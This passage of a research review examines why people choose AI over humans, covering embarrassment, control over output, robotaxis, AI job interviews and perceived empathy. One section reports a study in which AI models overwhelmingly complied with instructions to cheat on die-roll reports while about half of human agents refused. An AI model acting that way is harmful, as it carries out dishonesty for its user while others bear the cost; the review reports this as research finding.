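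A second experiment, with 744 people, varied both the embarrassment and the advisers' described competence. People chose the AI if either the problem was embarrassing enough, such as being caught overstating one's qualifications, or the AI was skilled enough. The researchers conclude that people trade off embarrassment against competence. A client will put up with judgement from a human who seems more expert, but only up to a point.

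In the third experiment, people described an embarrassing money or technology problem of their own to a human or an AI adviser, and earned more if they disclosed more. They justified their behaviour 33 per cent of the time to a human and 15 per cent of the time to an AI. This suggests that they felt less judged by the AI, but it doesn't show that the AI received better information, because an excuse can include facts the adviser may need. For example, a client might explain that she overspent while recovering from surgery.

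The evidence about choice comes from imagined problems. The experiment with real problems measured what people wrote, not whom they preferred. Peng and colleagues found that travellers may prefer AI in very embarrassing situations, which is at least consistent with these results.

This motive conflicts directly with human oversight. So notes that the appeal disappears if clients think a human will eventually see what they told the AI. A company that has staff read its chatbot's conversations to catch bad advice may therefore drive away the people who came to avoid being read. (A professional may have the opposite worry about being judged. If a clerk defers to the AI whenever they disagree, her manager may wonder why the office needs her.)

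### Being able to adjust the answer

People also accept an algorithm more readily if they can change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict the percentile scores of 20 real high school students on a mathematics test. Participants could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5.

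When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32 per cent used them. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent used them, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73 per cent did. Both of these groups also made more accurate forecasts than the group that could not make changes, because more of them used the model.

The second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control was necessary. Of those who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 47 per cent used the model. Of those who could, 71 per cent used it when they could adjust a forecast by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 per cent when the limit was 2. Since the model's average error was 17.5 percentiles, an adjustment of 2 could hardly ever correct a serious mistake. Participants with that limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average.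 They seem to have wanted some say in the result, but not necessarily enough to change it much.

In a third experiment, with 818 people, those who could modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose it again. This is useful for a company that wants better forecasts, because the model usually is better and people's adjustments often make forecasts worse. It is more worrying for a benefits office where a clerk can make small edits to the AI's drafts but can't reject them, because the edits may raise her opinion of the system without enabling her to correct it. However, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were forecasting for their own bonus, and nobody had asked them to look for errors.

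The wish for control may not be specific to machines. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred to use another participant's forecasts when they could modify them. The result is also in tension with Li and colleagues' meta-analysis, which found that user involvement made no difference to acceptance. This may be because Dietvorst and colleagues' strictest condition bound people to all 20 forecasts in advance, which took away more control than most products do.

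How much people will give up for control depends on what they are choosing. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports conjoint experiments, in which people compare two options side by side and researchers vary several features of each. The options were a human expert and an algorithm. Each offered a high or low benefit and either left the final decision to the user or made it for them. About 210 people took part in each experiment and rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

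In the investment experiments, the benefit was an expected return of 3 or 21 per cent, and in the dating experiment, it was a match with 75 or 95 per cent accuracy. The table shows how much of the variation in people's ratings each feature accounted for.

| Experiment | Algorithm's benefit | Human's benefit | Final say with algorithm | Final say with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 25.5% | 20.1% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
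| Investment of a real £1 | 24.8% | 21.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Imagined dating service | 10.1% | 7.5% | 14.8% | 13.3% |

When investing, people mostly chose the higher return, and in the experiment with a real £1, having the final say had no statistically significant effect. In dating, the final say mattered more than accuracy. The benefits are hard to compare across the two domains, because the gap between returns of 21 and 3 per cent is much starker than the gap between 95 and 75 per cent accuracy. The effects of control are easier to compare, because the researchers varied it in the same way each time. Having the final say changed the average rating by 0.5 to 0.7 points in the imagined investment and by 1.7 points in dating. Few people would mind losing control of a pound, so the result with real money may not extend to a pension.

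### Someone else to do the cheating

People feel less guilty about cheating when somebody else does it for them, and less guilty still when their instructions never mention it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether machines make this possible. Their 597 participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent per point reported, so reporting a six every time paid best. One group reported the rolls themselves. Three other groups had a machine report for them, and each group used a different kind of instruction.

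About 95 per cent of those who reported for themselves were honest. Honesty fell to about 75 per cent when people had to write an explicit rule for what the machine should report for each roll, and to about 50 per cent when they trained it by picking one of three sets of example data. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent were honest. (Only people who set the dial fully to accuracy counted as honest, so some of the rest may have meant something milder than cheating.)

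This shows what people ask of a machine once they are using one, but not that they choose machines in order to cheat. In a second experiment, 801 people could decide whether to delegate. About half did, whatever type of instruction they could give, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the instructions could be vague. In a third, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the AI than from the human.

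When told to cheat fully, the AI models overwhelmingly complied, while about half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. But as long as AI is more likely than people to follow dishonest instructions, anyone who wants something dishonest done has a practical reason to choose AI.

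The absence of a human listener, which helps debtors speak frankly, also makes lying more comfortable, and there is more direct evidence that people choose a machine when they want to lie. In an experiment that the University of Michigan School of Information describes, people reported coin flips for a cash prize. Nine per cent cheated when they reported to a person, compared with 22 per cent when they reported to an automated bot. In a further experiment, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2020) found that dishonest people preferred to deal with a machine when they had an opportunity to cheat.

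Delegating to other people can also create moral distance, and delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an older experiment in which people who had to share money through human agents tended to choose the agents who would give away the least. The paper itself found that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where the whole group shared a risk. How people behave when they delegate to a machine therefore depends heavily on the task and on how they instruct the machine.

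### Why people still want a person

Two influential papers from 2019 explain why the same people may refuse an AI in other cases. Longoni and colleagues found that patients reject medical AI because they worry it will neglect what is unique about them, according to Schaap and colleagues' summary. Castelo and colleagues found that people are more averse to AI for subjective tasks, which involve taste or emotion, than for objective ones such as predicting share prices.

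Many job applicants fear that an AI will neglect what is unusual about them. Malin et al. (2025) note that applicants tend to prefer human recruiters and think them fairer. In a survey of 30,000 workers by the recruitment company Adecco, job seekers in 19 of 22 industries valued human judgement more than AI for assessing unusual skills and experience (Euronews, 2025). Their most common concern, at 42 per cent, was that an AI might miss body language or tone of voice in an interview. These are stated preferences, and applicants may overestimate how much attention a busy recruiter pays to an unusual career.

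People may also want somebody to recognise what they have achieved. Knowledge at Wharton's *How do customers feel about algorithms* describes research in which customers were less happy about a favourable decision when an algorithm had made it, presumably because approval from a person feels more like a compliment. They were equally unhappy about an unfavourable decision from either source.

The Hamburg experiment contains a hint of the same thing. Participants who had earned more than their partner by effort or talent were somewhat more likely to choose the human decider, while those who had earned more by luck were not. Chugunova and Luhan found no sign that these participants were calculating which decider would let them keep more tokens. The human was the worse choice for that purpose, because human deciders tended to divide the tokens more equally than the algorithm did.

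The evidence that subjective tasks put people off is more mixed. Schaap and colleagues found a slight preference for the human in dating (*d* = −0.23) and none in investment, as Castelo and colleagues would predict. But most of the Hamburg participants wanted the algorithm to share out tokens, a task with no objectively correct answer. Logg and colleagues' participants also gave an algorithm's advice more weight than human advice when predicting romantic attraction. Perhaps subjectivity didn't put people off in these two experiments because the algorithm openly drew on many people's opinions.

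Some of people's reluctance to choose AI may also come from how researchers have described the options. In AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023), Schaap complains that earlier studies offered people a diagnosis from an empathetic doctor or from a robot that was good at mathematics. Someone who picks the doctor may want empathy, and might accept it from a machine.

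### Which reasons justify less checking

In a Brookings survey, *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, people chose an algorithm 52.2 per cent of the time, and cost, speed and accuracy strongly affected their choices. All three can make an AI better for the person choosing it, but only accuracy reduces the number of errors that a reviewer would have to catch. Suppose a benefits office finds that claimants prefer its AI to its clerks, and proposes to stop reviewing the AI's decisions. The claimants' preference supports the proposal only if it rests on evidence that the AI decides well, such as reliable figures on the error rates of the AI and the clerks.

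People's expectation that an AI will be neutral counts as evidence if someone has tested the system for bias. The Hamburg algorithm did ignore the paintings, so anyone who chose it for its impartiality was right about that. Stoeckel and colleagues' respondents had no such grounds for worrying less about AI recruiters. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes a "softer" aversion, in which people prefer humans in the abstract without clear evidence about which performs better. People can prefer AI in the same abstract way, and such a preference doesn't justify checking the AI less.

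Relief from embarrassment is a real benefit, and a client seeking debt advice is the best judge of whether she feels it. But a chatbot that never makes her feel ashamed can still give her bad advice. Her preference is a good reason to keep her conversations private, and a company can do that while testing the chatbot on invented cases. A chatbot that people like because it flatters them can also give bad advice, and the flattery may itself be the error.

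If people accept an AI because they can adjust its output, their acceptance is not a reason to take that ability away. It also doesn't show that the ability is useful, since participants accepted the AI even when they could adjust its output by at most two percentiles. A preference that comes from moral distance is a reason to check the AI more, because the person who chooses it benefits when it follows instructions, while someone else bears the consequences.

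The reasons for wanting a human need the same scrutiny. A claimant may be reluctant to have an AI decide her case because she thinks it will ignore circumstances that matter, such as an illness that explains a gap in her record. If she is right, the office can learn from her reluctance which cases a clerk should look at. If the AI takes such circumstances into account better than the clerks do, her reluctance may be a reason to explain the system better, but not to have a clerk repeat its work.

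## What do people choose when the choice is real?

Many experiments on preference for AI ask people to imagine a choice, or pay them small sums for making a good one. Robotaxi passengers spend their own money and risk their own safety, and job applicants who pick an AI interviewer could miss out on the job. Large numbers of people in both situations choose the AI. Their choices are hard to interpret, though, because they may have wanted something that came with the AI, such as an empty front seat or an interview at a convenient time. Customers who use a company's chatbot may not have chosen it.

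### Paying extra for a car without a driver

In spring 2025 the analysis company Obi compared a month of San Francisco fares from Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, with those from Uber and Lyft, whose cars have human drivers. The average Waymo ride cost 31 per cent more than an Uber and 41 per cent more than a Lyft, according to heise's *Waymo robotaxis are more expensive and arrive later than the competition*. Passengers also had to wait noticeably longer for a Waymo, especially in the afternoon and evening. Obi surveyed Waymo customers in three cities as well, and more than 70 per cent said they preferred it to its competitors. (This is less impressive than it sounds, since people who dislike a service tend not to be its customers.)

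By late 2025 Obi put Waymo's premium at 12.7 per cent over Uber and 27.3 per cent over Lyft. Even these figures overstate the difference for passengers who tip, because a robotaxi has no driver to tip. On a $20 Uber fare, a passenger who tips 15 per cent pays $23. The same ride in a Waymo costs $26.20 at a premium of 31 per cent and $22.54 at 12.7 per cent, so by late 2025 the robotaxi would have been slightly cheaper for her.

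Fares also can't show how many people would pay the premium. A company with a limited number of cars can fill them by charging a price that only the keenest passengers will pay. So the premium is good evidence that some people in San Francisco valued a Waymo ride well above an Uber ride in 2025, but the typical resident may have been unwilling to pay anything extra.

Waymo grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, as Oh reports in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. The company's public figure has barely changed since. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Alphabet gave no weekly number in its July and October results calls, and that a Waymo spokesperson still said "over half a million" on 17 November 2026. But data from California's regulator suggest that ridership there has kept rising. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's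 California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, Waymo's busiest month in the state, or about 357,000 a week.

Some of this growth reflects supply, because people can take robotaxis only where they operate. Waymo had opened to the public in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Tens of thousands of people had signed up for access in the three newest, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. These sign-ups are more direct evidence of demand, although they didn't commit anyone to paying for a ride.

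People who start using Waymo don't necessarily give up human drivers. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) uses emailed receipts from established Uber riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area to compare 268 people who began using Waymo in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never used it. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell by 13.8 per cent among the Waymo adopters and by 13.2 per cent among the others. Across Uber, Lyft and Waymo together, the adopters averaged 22.8 rides in the first of those six-month periods and 25.3 in the second, while the others fell from 12.9 to 11.4.

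The Waymo adopters did not cut back on Uber faster than other people did, as they should have if they had simply preferred machines to drivers. They still took about 16 Uber trips each in the first half of 2026. They may have used Waymo mainly for extra journeys or in place of Lyft, or they may have wanted it more often than it was available. Before they tried Waymo, they took 72 per cent more Uber trips than the comparison group. YipitData warns that they selected themselves, so the comparison cannot show what Waymo caused.

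### Why riders are more comfortable than everyone else

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 71 per cent expected to feel "not too" or "not at all" comfortable if they took a ride without a human driver, and 7 per cent expected to feel extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). But among the 5 per cent who had ridden in one, 40 per cent said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not.

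Riding in a driverless car may make people more comfortable with the technology, but the same figures could arise if rides never changed anyone's mind and comfortable people were keener to try one. Out of 1,000 adults, Pew's percentages imply about 50 riders, of whom 20 are very comfortable, and 930 non-riders, of whom about 47 are. About 30 per cent of the very comfortable people (20 of 67) have therefore taken a ride, compared with 3 per cent of the others (30 of about 913). Self-selection could explain the whole gap if very comfortable people were about nine times as likely to try a robotaxi. That is a big difference, but not an absurd one for a service that few people can reach and that has usually cost more than the alternative.

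Experience could also explain the whole gap, if riders began with the same attitudes as everyone else and a ride raised the share who were very comfortable from 5 per cent to 40. There is some reason to expect a ride to make people more comfortable, because people in the 2015 forecasting experiments lost confidence in a statistical model after watching it make mistakes, and robotaxi passengers almost never see a mistake. Both explanations are probably partly right. A researcher could measure the effect of riding by offering free rides to a random half of a group of willing residents and later surveying everyone in the group.

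Sixty per cent of people who had ridden in a driverless car did not say they would be very comfortable in one. We would therefore overestimate public confidence if we judged it by ridership, and we might have doubted that Waymo could fill its cars if we had relied on the 71 per cent figure.

People can live near robotaxis and still not think them safe. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo already operated. Five per cent had used an autonomous ride-hailing service in the past year, while 28 per cent had used a conventional one. Only 9 per cent considered autonomous vehicles safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. The researchers say residents may distrust the technology or worry about how other drivers will react to it. People outside the United States are also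 wary. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found the British the most wary, with 73 per cent uneasy about driverless cars.

### What else the passenger is buying

People who order a Waymo choose an automated driver, but they also choose to ride without a stranger. The Los Angeles survey suggests that this matters a great deal. Hardly any respondents thought robotaxis were safe from crashes, but 23 per cent rated them safe or very safe from harassment and crime, compared with 17 per cent for Uber and Lyft. Among women, the figures were 21 and 13 per cent. A woman who takes a Waymo home at night to avoid a stranger may have no opinion about how well it drives, or might even think a human would drive better.

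People also want privacy for milder reasons. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people in their teens and twenties who had used robotaxis in Chinese cities. The passengers treated the car as a semi-private space, where they felt freer to do personal activities than they would in front of a driver. They knew the company was monitoring the inside of the car and adjusted their behaviour, but were generally indifferent to the data collection. They also liked that the driving and the ride were consistent from one trip to the next.

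These passengers had first tried a robotaxi largely because it was cheap, because friends recommended it, or because they were curious. Low prices therefore drew people to robotaxis in China, while people in San Francisco chose them despite the price. Curiosity is a weak predictor of what people will do later, and 12 of the 18 interviewees had taken five rides or fewer. But curiosity can't be the whole explanation, since one had taken 67 rides and another more than 100.

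The car itself also affects the choice. Uber passengers get whatever car the driver owns, whereas Waymo chooses and maintains its own fleet, so its passengers may be paying for a newer or cleaner car rather than for the software. To isolate the effect of the driver, a company would have to offer the same car at the same price and waiting time, sometimes with a human at the wheel. Deng and He describe studies that do something like the reverse, in which passengers believe they are in a driverless car while a driver sits hidden from view. If passengers knew about the hidden driver, they would still have nearly as much privacy as in a driverless car. If they still preferred the driverless car, their preference would have more to do with the driving.

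Obi's riders had chosen to travel without a human driver, but they also wanted humans to monitor the cars remotely. These wishes are compatible, because a remote monitor can't harass a passenger or make conversation with her. Deng and He's interviewees worried about emergencies, when a remote monitor would be most useful.

### Choosing an AI interviewer

Job applicants tend to say they prefer human recruiters. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested what applicants do when a real job is at stake. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications and randomly divided the 67,056 eligible ones among three groups. A human recruiter interviewed applicants in the first group, an AI interviewed those in the second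 by voice, and those in the third could choose between the two. The AI followed the same guide as the recruiters and disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI.

Of the 13,079 applicants who made a choice, 78 per cent chose the AI interviewer. This is one of the clearest revealed preferences for AI in any field experiment, but several things besides how the AI conducts interviews could explain it.

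Speed is the most obvious reason to choose the AI. Applicants could talk to it at any time, including right after they received the invitation. Among people who applied remotely and eventually started a job, the median time from application to interview was about 8 hours with the AI and 12 with a recruiter. The averages were further apart, at 0.56 and 1.93 days, because a few applicants waited a long time for a human. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), Jabarian lists constant availability among the key reasons for the choice. An early interview is useful to people in this market because they apply to several firms at once.

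The way the firm asked may also have led more applicants to choose the AI. If a remote applicant didn't respond to the invitation in time, the AI called her, explained how it worked and then asked her to choose. Someone already on the phone with the AI may find it easier to carry on than to arrange another call. But when people applied in person at one of the firm's centres, a recruiter asked them to choose, and 69 per cent still chose the AI, compared with 82 per cent of remote applicants. The 69 per cent figure is more convincing because applicants might hesitate to tell a recruiter face to face that they would rather talk to a machine.

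Applicants may also have chosen the interviewer they thought would make them look better. Those who picked the AI scored lower on average on the language test (3.14 out of 6, against 3.37) and the analytical test (47.5 out of 100, against 49.8). Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, which describes a related paper by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, treats the choice as strategic: applicants who expect to charm a recruiter ask for one, while those who expect to stumble may prefer the AI. In Jabarian and Reshidi's model, a firm that notices this can use the choice to judge ability, which benefits strong applicants and leaves weak ones worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random. An applicant who understood this might choose a human to look confident, even if she would enjoy the AI interview more.

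Some applicants may have hoped for fairer treatment. Jabarian reports that 80 per cent of women and 76 per cent of men chose the AI, a statistically significant difference. In a survey after the interviews, 3.3 per cent of applicants interviewed by the AI said they felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0 per cent of those interviewed by a recruiter. These percentages rest on fewer than a hundred such reports, and only 14 per cent of invited applicants completed the survey. Jabarian also says that the researchers found no bias against women in the human interviews or the decisions. If so, the AI's advantage came more from what applicants feared or perceived than from how recruiters behaved.

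People's general opinions of AI made little difference to whether they chose the AI interviewer. Among survey respondents, 77 per cent of those who expected AI to affect them well at work had chosen it, as had 65 per cent of those who expected it to affect them badly. Most of the pessimists still chose the AI when it was useful to them, so their general attitudes alone would have been a poor guide to their behaviour.

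### How the interviews turned out

Jabarian and Henkel also compared the two groups that had no choice. Talking to an AI apparently did not harm applicants' chances. Out of every 1,000 applicants, about 97 received an offer after an AI interview and 87 after a human one, and about 54 and 46, respectively, were still in the job a month after starting. When surveyed, 61 per cent of the firm's recruiters predicted that the AI's interviews would be of lower quality, and only 15 per cent predicted that they would lead to more offers.

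Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to, but they were about as willing to recommend the firm after an AI interview as after a human one. The AI covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for human interviewers, which gave recruiters more information. The 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* adds that workers hired through AI interviews were no less productive, and attributes the AI's success to interviews that were more consistent but still responsive to each applicant.

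*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, calls these results "unusually direct outcome evidence". It also warns that a fluent conversation can reward a style of speaking that has nothing to do with the job. This is less of a worry for call-centre work, where speaking well is much of the job, than for accountancy. The experiment covers only one recruitment firm and entry-level jobs. Jabarian disclosed a five-year research partnership with the firm and an unpaid position as its Chief AI Economist, which he accepted a few weeks before publishing the August 2025 version.

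In all three groups, applicants knew that a human recruiter would decide whom to hire. The recruiter saw the test results and could read the interview transcript and listen to the recording. So 78 per cent of applicants chose an AI to ask the questions, but a person still judged the answers. Someone who wants a quick, patient interview could choose the AI and still be horrified by the idea of an AI rejecting her.

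The recruiters used their own judgment when reviewing the AI's interviews. They scored these interviews somewhat higher than their own, but when deciding on offers they gave those scores less weight and the language test more. Offers also took longer after AI interviews. Among remote applicants who eventually started a job, the median wait between interview and offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one, probably because a recruiter who had not been present had to catch up. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 with a recruiter, though the difference was only marginally significant. Applicants who chose the AI because it was quick may therefore have started work no sooner, and perhaps later.

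### When the AI does the judging

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment from Monash University in which 3,296 people in the United States applied for real jobs as programmers, web designers or content creators. The researchers told applicants that they had passed the first stage, then randomly varied the next step. Some only had to click a link to confirm their interest. Others had to attend a live interview on Zoom or record their answers alone on an online platform. The researchers also varied whether a human or an AI would assess the recorded answers, and applicants knew which it would be.

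Applicants in this experiment could not choose between a human and an AI, but they showed what they thought of the process by continuing or dropping out.

| What the applicant had to do | Who would assess it | Share who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | – | 85% |
| Attend a live online interview | Human | 68% |
| Record audio answers | Human | 44% |
| Record audio answers | AI | 42% |
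| Record video answers | Human | 39% |
| Record video answers | AI | 36% |

Replacing the live interview with a recorded one cost far more applicants than replacing the human assessor with an AI. On average, AI assessment lowered completion by 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a loss of about 7 points and a gain of about 1, so Avery and colleagues can't rule out that an AI judge deters some people. But they can rule out that it deters anything like as many as an empty screen does. (The live interview group had only 94 people, so its 68 per cent is a rough figure.)

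Recorded interviews also drove away good applicants. Among people with a college degree, 87 per cent continued when they only had to click a link, 67 per cent when they had a live interview and 41 per cent when they had to record their answers. In a separate experiment with 606 people who said they would apply for such jobs, Avery and colleagues found two likely reasons. People expected a firm using recorded interviews to invite more candidates, and so expected more competition, and they thought the process was less fair.

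This helps explain why the AI in the Philippines was popular even though it also removed the human interviewer. It asked follow-up questions and answered applicants' own, so they still had a conversation. Women in the Philippines were more likely than men to choose the AI, but in the Monash experiment they were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. They were as likely as men to continue when they only had to click a link. Knowing only that an interview is automated is therefore not enough to predict how people will react.

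The belief about competition may matter even when applicants never speak to a machine. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers on a service that matches them with employers. Participation was about a quarter lower when the researchers disclosed that AI did the matching than when they said humans did or didn't say. People who expect AI to bring in many rivals may stay away even if they don't object to how it judges them.

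The applicants whom AI assessment put off may have made a mistake. Avery and colleagues had both professional recruiters and the platform's AI score every completed interview, and looked the applicants up on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as predictive of success, such as finding a new job or holding a senior one, as the recruiters' scores. The share of women would also have been over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists drawn up by an AI. Strong candidates, especially women, therefore had some reason to welcome the AI assessor, but applicants could not have known this when they decided whether to continue.

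### When nobody else answers

Customers who contact a company often reach a chatbot first, and sometimes can't reach anyone else. The company may then report how many conversations the chatbot finished without passing the customer to an employee. That figure doesn't measure preference, because it includes customers who gave up as well as those who got what they needed. For example, if an airline's chatbot finishes 800 of 1,000 conversations, the figure is the same whether all 800 customers were satisfied or 300 of them had looked for a way to reach a person and failed to find one.

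A preference for humans can go unnoticed when people are offered only an AI. In the interview experiment, 22 per cent of applicants who could choose picked a human. When the firm assigned applicants to the AI, only about 5 per cent of interviews ended because the applicant refused to go on talking to it. A firm that had offered only the AI and counted refusals might have concluded that 95 per cent of applicants were content with it, even though more than a fifth would probably have chosen a human recruiter.

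The 22 per cent and the 5 per cent measure different strengths of feeling. Most of those who would pick a human evidently don't mind the AI enough to walk away from a possible job. Similarly, a customer who needs a refund loses her money if she gives up, so she may use the chatbot only because the company gives her no other way to claim. People will put up with worse treatment when a service matters more to them, so a low refusal rate is weaker evidence of what they prefer when the stakes are high.

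Even when customers can see a button for reaching a human, they may choose a chatbot that answers at once over a twenty-minute queue for an employee simply because they are short of time. To learn which its customers prefer, a company could show both options with their waiting times and randomly vary the wait for a human. If most people chose the chatbot even when an employee could answer immediately, they would prefer the chatbot itself. If they switched to the employee once the queue disappeared, their earlier choices would mostly have reflected the wait. The company could use the results to decide how many employees to keep, whereas the number of finished conversations would always be a reason to keep fewer.

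The quality of the chatbot matters too, and experience with older systems is a poor guide to it. In *Are AI Interviews Better?*, the host recalls automated phone systems as "infuriating", and Jabarian agrees but distinguishes them from a voice AI that can follow what a caller says and ask sensible questions. Most applicants chose the new system despite people's dislike of the older ones. People may respond differently when an AI's task is to get something from them. Debtors can't choose who calls, but they can choose how seriously to take the call, and Jabarian and Henkel cite experiments by Choi and colleagues in which AI callers were less effective than humans at collecting debts.

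### What a choice is evidence of

A real choice shows that someone preferred one option as a whole to another, at a particular price and waiting time. Such choices are enough to refute the claims that people will refuse an AI whenever something important is at stake and that only AI enthusiasts will choose one. Surveys of how comfortable people feel would not have shown that hundreds of thousands of people a week would ride in driverless cars, and the recruiters who expected the AI to interview badly were wrong.

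How well people's choices reflect quality depends on what they can observe. After a few rides, a passenger knows whether the car is clean and brakes gently, but she has learned almost nothing about the risk of a serious crash. Suppose one service has a serious crash every 100,000 rides and another every 50,000. A passenger who takes 100 rides has a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding one with the safer service and a 99.8 per cent chance with the other. She could use the more dangerous service for years and remain satisfied, so her loyalty can't replace the crash statistics that a regulator collects from the whole fleet.

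Choosing AI also affects people who had no say in the choice. A cyclist may have to share the road with a robotaxi, and an applicant may lose a job to someone who interviewed better with an AI. The number of passengers who choose Waymo doesn't show whether cyclists accept the risk.

Most of these people have not chosen to do without human checks either. The applicants in the Philippines picked an AI interviewer expecting a recruiter to make the decision, and Obi's riders wanted humans to keep watching the cars. The Monash experiment comes closest to testing a process without humans, because some applicants knew that an AI would assess them, and they completed the interview nearly as often as the others. But they were deciding whether to record a few answers for a job they had already applied for. To learn whether applicants would accept an AI's final decision, a firm would have to let them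 choose between an interview that an AI decides alone and an equally quick one whose result a recruiter reviews.

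## Why do people rate AI's personal advice highly and still ask for a human?

People tend to rate AI's replies to personal troubles highly because the replies read as warm and attentive. Many still ask for a human because they want somebody to understand them and care. These preferences seem contradictory partly because researchers measure them differently. People who rate a reply without knowing its source can judge only the text, but people who know or choose the source also judge who or what wrote the reply.

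### Hiding the source and changing it

In a blind comparison, people rate a human's text and an AI's text without knowing which is which, so any difference in the ratings comes from the texts. A labelled comparison keeps the text the same and changes only the stated source, so it measures how people's beliefs about the source affect their ratings. AI can do well in a blind comparison and still do badly in a labelled one.

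Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, combined the designs in a literary task. They took 30 pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one dull story about a bus passenger in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions. Then they asked 556 people which version fitted each style better. People picked the AI's version 55.3 per cent of the time when they did not know the source, 47.8 per cent when the labels were true and 61.5 per cent when the researchers had swapped the labels. (Thirteen AI models did the same task, and swapping the labels moved their choices by 34 percentage points, compared with 14 for people. Using an AI as the judge therefore doesn't remove this bias.)

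### Feeling heard

AI starts with a larger lead in emotional support. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a human and one from GPT-4. In the first experiment, which hid the sources, the researchers used replies from the five most compassionate writers in a group of ten. The 54 raters still gave the AI's replies 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the human replies 3.50 (*d* = 0.73).

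In the third experiment, volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies, and 247 people rated the replies. The AI's replies scored 0.83 points higher than the volunteers' when raters did not know the source and 0.38 points higher when they did, so labeling the source cut the AI's lead by just over half. Raters also chose which reply better addressed the situation. The table shows how often people picked the AI's text in this experiment, in a similar one with the selected writers, and in the Queneau task.

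| Experiment | Human writers | Source hidden | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues | Selected members of the public | 68% | 57% |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues | Crisis-line volunteers | 74% | 62% |
| Haverals and Martin | Queneau, in translation | 55% | 48% |

The AI lost 7 to 12 percentage points each time the replies were correctly labeled, but its lead in emotional support was large enough that it stayed ahead there. This doesn't show that GPT-4 would be better on a crisis line, because the volunteers were trained to talk to callers by telephone, and here they wrote single replies to fictional people. The raters were also bystanders, who may be easier to please than someone with a real problem.

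In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked participants to describe a complex situation they were dealing with, then gave them a reply from an AI or another person. The researchers also varied whether they told participants that an AI or a person had written the reply, regardless of who actually had. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed an AI had written to them. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues note that people felt equally heard by the AI and the human when the labels were true. The humans had no training in giving support, so matching them was not especially difficult.

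People also need more from advice than feeling heard. Someone who has just found a lump needs to know that she should see a doctor, even though Yin and colleagues suggest that practical advice may do less to make people feel heard.

### What the label takes away

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested the effect of the label alone by using AI to write every reply. Across nine studies, 6,282 people shared emotional experiences and received replies labelled as coming from a human or an AI. They found the "human" replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, puts the effect in one of these studies at 0.34 standard deviations in favour of the human label. Her replication, a Stanford class project with 272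 participants and a newer model, found 0.47. Even so, both the group shown "human" replies and the group shown "AI" replies rated them above 8 out of 10 on average.

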